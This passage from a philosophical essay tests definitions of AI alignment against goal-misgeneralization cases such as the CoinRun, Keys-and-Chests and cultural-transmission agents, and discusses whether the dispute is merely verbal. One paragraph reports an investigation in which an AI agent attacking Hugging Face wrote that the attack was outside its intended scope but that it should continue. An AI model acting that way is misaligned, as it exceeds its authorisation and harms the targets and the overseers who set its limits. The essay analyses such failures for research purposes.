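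Butlin thinks this is too lenient, since it would also count AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, as an agent. He also requires an agent to be capable of instrumental behaviour, which means producing an output because it helps to bring about good results later. AlexNet doesn't meet this requirement, because its labels don't affect which photograph it sees next. A reinforcement learner's actions affect what it encounters next, and its training favours actions that lead to later rewards, so Butlin concludes that reinforcement learners are agents in a minimal sense. His reasoning covers all three game-playing agents, though he doesn't discuss them.

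Dretske's conditions also affect whether a false belief about the coin can excuse the CoinRun agent. The network learned to jump in response to internal states that correlate with gaps and enemies, so it has "beliefs" about those. If no state that tracks the coin helps choose its actions, it has no belief about the coin, and therefore no false belief to excuse it. It might still have one, because any state that tracked the end of the level in training also tracked the coin, and the theory as described doesn't determine which of the two that state represents.

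A history of learning may show that an agent has a goal without showing that the goal is the one its trainers rewarded. Someone who accepts Butlin's view that goals come from a history of learning might also defend the agent on that basis. Training reinforced running right because it led to the coin, so perhaps the agent is trying to get the coin and is just mistaken about how. Christiano rejects this kind of inference because, although evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, it would be wrong to conclude that people are therefore motivated to maximize it.

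Minimal agency may also be insufficient for the definition to apply. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin attributes a richer form of agency, "action for reasons", to systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead. An honest mistake seems to be a flaw in someone's reasons, and it is doubtful that a network that doesn't look ahead has reasons. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that many theories of belief and desire allow language agents to have both, but those agents store information and plans as sentences, and these three networks don't.

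One could avoid the dispute by using "trying" in a weaker sense. *Agency from a causal perspective* takes agency to be "acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction", and the CoinRun agent certainly acts as if it were trying to go right. But this reading leaves nothing for the agent to be mistaken about, so Christiano's definition would no longer excuse honest mistakes and would become another way of judging by the goal inferred from behaviour.

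Words like "believes" and "wants" add least to a description of the CoinRun agent, because it has no memory and seeing a coin isn't known to change its course much. They add more for the Keys-and-Chests agent, which can see how many keys it holds and could plausibly get the number wrong. They fit the cultural-transmission agent best, because it learns a visiting order from its partner, remembers it after the partner has gone and acts on it, and the order can be right or wrong. It is natural to say that this agent believes the order is correct, and we can still meaningfully ask what it wants the order for.

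## Which features of the cases change the verdict

Langosco et al. and Shah et al. said only that their agents' goals had misgeneralized. The verdicts below come from applying the definitions to those agents. An agent counts as aligned in its outputs if it completed its task, and in its inferred goal if the goal that best explains its behaviour is the intended one.

| Way of judging | When | CoinRun | Keys and chests | Cultural transmission |
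|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Training | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Outputs | Testing | Misaligned | Depends on whether it opens every chest | Misaligned |
| Dispositions | Both | Depends on the share of moved coins in the range | Depends on the share of mazes with spare keys, and on whether delay counts | Depends on the share of anti-experts in the range |
| Goal inferred from behaviour | Training | Depends on the prior | Depends on the prior | Depends on the prior |
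| Goal inferred from behaviour | Testing | Misaligned | Depends on how much it values keys compared with chests | Misaligned |
| Goal inside the network | Both | Depends on whether a direction counts as an outcome | Depends on internals nobody is known to have studied | Depends on what its neurons do, which is untested |
| Trying, de dicto | Both | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
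| Trying, de re | Both | Depends on whether it expects the coin further right | Depends on whether it wants keys for themselves | Depends on whether it trusts its partner or wants to copy it |

The verdict on an agent's outputs and the verdict on its inferred goal both change between training and testing, although the network stays the same. The first changes because it covers different episodes, and the second changes because the observer has more evidence.

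### How tightly training tied the two goals together

In CoinRun's training levels, running right always led to the coin. Suppose the coin had been moved in 2 per cent of the 100,000 levels, and training had still produced an agent that ignored coins. (In the real experiment, this much variation changed the agent.) An observer could then have seen the agent skip coins in training, so the verdict on its inferred goal there would change from "depends on the prior" to "misaligned".

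If the coin had been somewhere other than the right-hand end in some training levels, the output verdict for training would stay "aligned" unless the pass mark was above 98 per cent. The dispositional verdict would also stay the same, because the range of circumstances it covers doesn't have to match the training levels. But it would be harder to excuse the agent by saying that it expected the coin at the right-hand end.

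In Keys-and-Chests, the goals of collecting keys and opening chests already favoured slightly different behaviour in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as only approximately non-distinguishing, because an agent that values keys collects them earlier than it should. Suppose an agent with one key is 10 steps from a chest and 10 steps, in the opposite direction, from another key. If it fetches the key first, it opens the chest at step 30 instead of step 10, which reduces the chest's discounted value by about 2 per cent. An observer who often saw this in training would have some evidence about the agent's goal before any test.

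In the cultural-transmission game, the partner's route matched the right order because the partner was reliable. Adding anti-experts to training would make the two match less often, but the result might depend on when the designers added them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then retrained many of them on a second object. The retrained agents still valued features of the first object, even features the second lacked.

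The evidence from coloured shapes is only suggestive about partners. But an agent that trained first with reliable partners and later with a mix of reliable and unreliable ones might keep more of its tendency to follow than one that trained with the mix from the start. The two could perform equally well at the end of training and still have different dispositions.

### Means, signs and accompaniments

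A key is a means of opening a chest, and the partner's route is a sign of the right order, but the right-hand end of a CoinRun level is just where the coin happened to be. The agent didn't need that end as a sign of the coin's position, because the coin was usually visible by the time the agent got there.

These differences affect whether a false belief could excuse the agent, but not the output or dispositional verdicts, since a missed coin counts the same whatever the reason the agent missed it. Suppose the coin stays locked until the character touches a switch at the right-hand end, and in training the coin is beside the switch. In the test, the coin is elsewhere and already unlocked, but the agent still runs past it to the switch.

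Running right is now a means to the coin, and the agent may want the coin but believe it is still locked. Researchers could check whether the agent goes back for the coin after touching the switch. If it does, it is aligned on the de re reading and completes the task late, like a Keys-and-Chests agent that collects spare keys first.

A language model agent also collects keys it doesn't need. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an agent that always fetched a key when it needed one to unlock a door. It also picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs when the key was useless, and in 67.3 per cent when one of two paths contained a useless key. The researchers conjecture that the language model associates keys with progress in games. If so, the agent picks up useless keys because of the model's earlier training, not because of rewards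 in these grids.

When several features accompany the intended goal, the network's biases influence which one the agent pursues. Brown and Young found that their agents generally followed shape more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, trained to reach a yellow line, usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Designers who wanted an agent to follow shape would therefore have depended on luck to get one.

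### Whether the agent could see that it was going wrong

The cultural-transmission agent receives its past reward as an input. An agent without that input that followed its partner in the same way would score just as badly behind an anti-expert, so the output-based verdict would still be "misaligned". An observer would also infer the same goal, because the movements would be the same. But this agent couldn't see its penalties, so it would be much more plausible that it wanted the right order and trusted the wrong partner.

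The dispositional verdict can change too, if the standard is the best that an agent with the same information could do. Suppose an episode has ten visits, a good partner leads the agent to ten correct spheres, and a fraction $q$ of partners are anti-experts. An agent that follows every partner earns on average

$$10(1-q) - 8q = 10 - 18q$$

If the agent can't see its rewards or tell the partners apart, it can either follow its partner or enter one sphere and stop, which always earns 1. Following is better as long as $q$ is below one half, so in that range an agent that follows everyone is taking the better option.

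An agent that can see its rewards has a third option, to follow its partner until the first penalty and then stop. This earns 10 points with a good partner and 0 with an anti-expert, or $10(1-q)$ on average. Following everyone earns $8q$ points less. If one partner in ten is an anti-expert, the difference is 0.8 points out of a possible 9, and an agent that follows everyone would fail a strict standard because of it.

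Seeing past rewards would help much less in CoinRun. The agent earns 0 at every step until it touches the coin, so its reward would stay at 0 as it ran past the coin.

None of the three agents is known to represent what its designers wanted, but some newer systems can write about what their designers wanted. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but that the agents should continue. If that text reflects what guided its actions, the de dicto reading applies to this agent, and it was misaligned.

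### What the failure costs

If wrong spheres carried no penalty, the agent following the anti-expert would end with 1 point instead of −8, so it would no longer do worse than having no agent. It would still fail its task, and its inferred goal would be the same. It could also still detect its mistake, because a correct sphere would earn 1 point and a wrong one 0.

Shah and colleagues varied the consequences of failure in an experiment. An agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back faster when more were left. The agent kept learning throughout. As it got better at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most copies of its world and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing.

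In other runs, the researchers changed the rules so that trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone. The agent again cut them all down, and this time the forest never recovered. In both versions, the agent's inferred goal when it overcuts is to chop trees as fast as possible. But under a dispositional definition that allows time to learn, the agent could count as aligned in the first version and not in the second.

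The size of the loss from each failure also affects how many failures a dispositional definition should allow. If a failure loses 1 point and people accept an average loss of 0.1 points per episode, the agent may fail in 10 per cent of episodes. If a failure loses 100 points, the same average loss allows failures in only 0.1 per cent. The size of the loss is not evidence of what the agent wants, so the motivational verdicts stay the same.

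### Whether the parts of the network agree

The CoinRun critic assigned value to the end wall, while the actor ran right. If the critic had assigned value to the coin instead and the actor had stayed the same, the agent would have moved exactly as it did, so the verdicts on outputs, dispositions and the inferred goal would not change.

The verdict on the goal inside the network could change. In the real agent, neither the actor nor the critic favours the coin. In the imagined agent, only the critic does, so people who locate the goal in the critic would call the agent aligned, while those who locate it in the actor would not. Calling it aligned is hard to accept, because the agent gets a coin only when the coin is already in its path.

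The imagined critic would still matter to a developer who resumed training with moved coins. Suppose it predicts a reward of 9 when the character is beside the coin and 2 after the character has run past it. Running past earns nothing, so the critic's estimate drops by about 7 with no reward to offset it, and training makes the actor less likely to run past again. The real critic, which largely ignores the coin, would give no such signal. However, Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent's goal could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

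### A coin-seeker and an agent that breaks down

Two other agents help test the definitions. One goes to the coin wherever it is. The other gets the coin in training but moves aimlessly when conditions change, like the cultural-transmission agent with its view upside down. A useful definition should count the first agent as aligned and lead to a reasonable verdict on the second.

| Way of judging | Coin-seeker | Agent that breaks down |
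|---|---|---|
| Outputs, by task | Aligned | Misaligned in the test |
| Outputs, by harm | Aligned | Aligned |
| Dispositions | Aligned for any mix of coin positions | Misaligned if the changed conditions have enough weight |
| Goal inferred from behaviour | Aligned in the test | No goal to judge in the test |
| Goal inside the network | Aligned if a representation of the coin guides it | Depends on whether it still has such a representation |
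| Trying, de dicto | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Trying, de re | Aligned | Aligned if it still wants the coin |

The task standard and the dispositional definition give sensible verdicts on both agents, but they give the broken agent the same verdict as one that competently runs past the coin. A verdict based on the inferred goal distinguishes these two failures, as it did in Langosco and colleagues' grid test.

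Motivational definitions are meant to allow a broken agent to count as aligned, though this may sound odd. The harm standard and the de dicto reading do worse on this check, because the harm standard classifies both agents as aligned and the de dicto reading classifies neither as aligned.

### Is the disagreement only about a word?

One objection is that everyone agrees about what the agents do and disagrees only about how to use "aligned". David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* discusses a similar case from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back. People have no reason to keep arguing once they separate the two meanings.

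Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree about anything. One can also replace the word with a separate term for each meaning. If "aligned₁" means that the agent got the coin in training, and "aligned₂" means that it would get the coin wherever the coin was placed, both sides can agree that the CoinRun agent is aligned₁ but not aligned₂. They might then disagree only about how often the agent will meet a moved coin, which is a factual question about where people will use it.

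The other disagreements come out differently:

- **Keys and chests:** How often the agent chases icons is a factual question, and so is whether the designers minded the delay. If people agree on both and still argue about the verdict, they are arguing about the pass mark or the word.
- **Cultural transmission, de re:** Whether the agent trusts its partner or just wants to copy it is a factual question, to the extent that the two explanations predict different behaviour with a partner that shows the right order and then wanders off.
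- **The goal inside the CoinRun network:** Experiments could show whether the actor represents a place. If it represents only a direction, whether to call that a goal is a question about words.
- **De dicto:** If people agree that the networks don't represent their designers, the choice between "misaligned" and "does not apply" is verbal.

The inferred goal in training is harder to classify. Two people may disagree about whether the CoinRun agent already had the wrong goal before the coin moved. If they ban "aligned", they will probably continue the argument with the word "goal". Speaks (2023), in *Verbal disputes about the content of experience*, calls this a "bump in the rug", because the verbal dispute has only moved to another word. The remedy is to ban "goal" too and ask, for example, whether a representation of the coin affected the actor's choices in training, a question that has an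 answer even if nobody knows it yet.

Chalmers allows for a few basic terms, such as "morally ought", where people may really disagree even though they can't restate the disagreement in other words. Speaks argues that a philosophical term of art can't be one of these, because people introduced it using words they already had. The same reasoning seems to apply to "aligned" as AI researchers use it, but less clearly to "trying" and "wanting", which are ordinary words.

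Even where the dispute is verbal, the definition a developer adopts will change the work they do. Shah and colleagues recommend several of the remedies in this table but don't assign them to definitions.

| Way of judging | What to measure | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Results in actual use | Monitor the agent and stop using it where it fails |
| Dispositions | Behaviour across deliberately varied levels | Train on moved coins, spare keys and unreliable partners |
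| Goal inferred from behaviour | Choices in distinguishing levels | Add such levels to training, or keep several models and ask a person when they disagree |
| Goal inside the network | What happens when researchers edit its representations | Select networks that behave well for good reasons |
| Trying, de re | Whether better information changes its behaviour | Correct the belief or retrain the desire, whichever is wrong |

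Developers can train on the relevant variations only if they think of them first. Keeping several models can make a system too cautious. For example, a coin-seeker and a right-runner would disagree in most levels with a moved coin, so a person would have to step in repeatedly. Brown and Young also developed a way to predict an agent's preferences from its training history, which could help with the dispositional measurements, but they tested it only in their mazes.

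Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, argues that a merely verbal dispute does not always lack substance. Chalmers says that words matter in law and contracts, and when they carry strong associations. The word "aligned" may matter in this way if people treat it as a reason to trust a system. Großmann notes that OpenAI and METR now count unauthorized or deceptive behaviour as misalignment even when it causes no harm, so a reader who takes "misaligned" to mean "harmful" would misunderstand their reports.

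People can also give the same verdict while disagreeing about the facts. Two people might both call the CoinRun agent aligned after training, one because it collected the coins and the other because they think it wants coins. Only the second would expect it to turn back for a coin it had passed.
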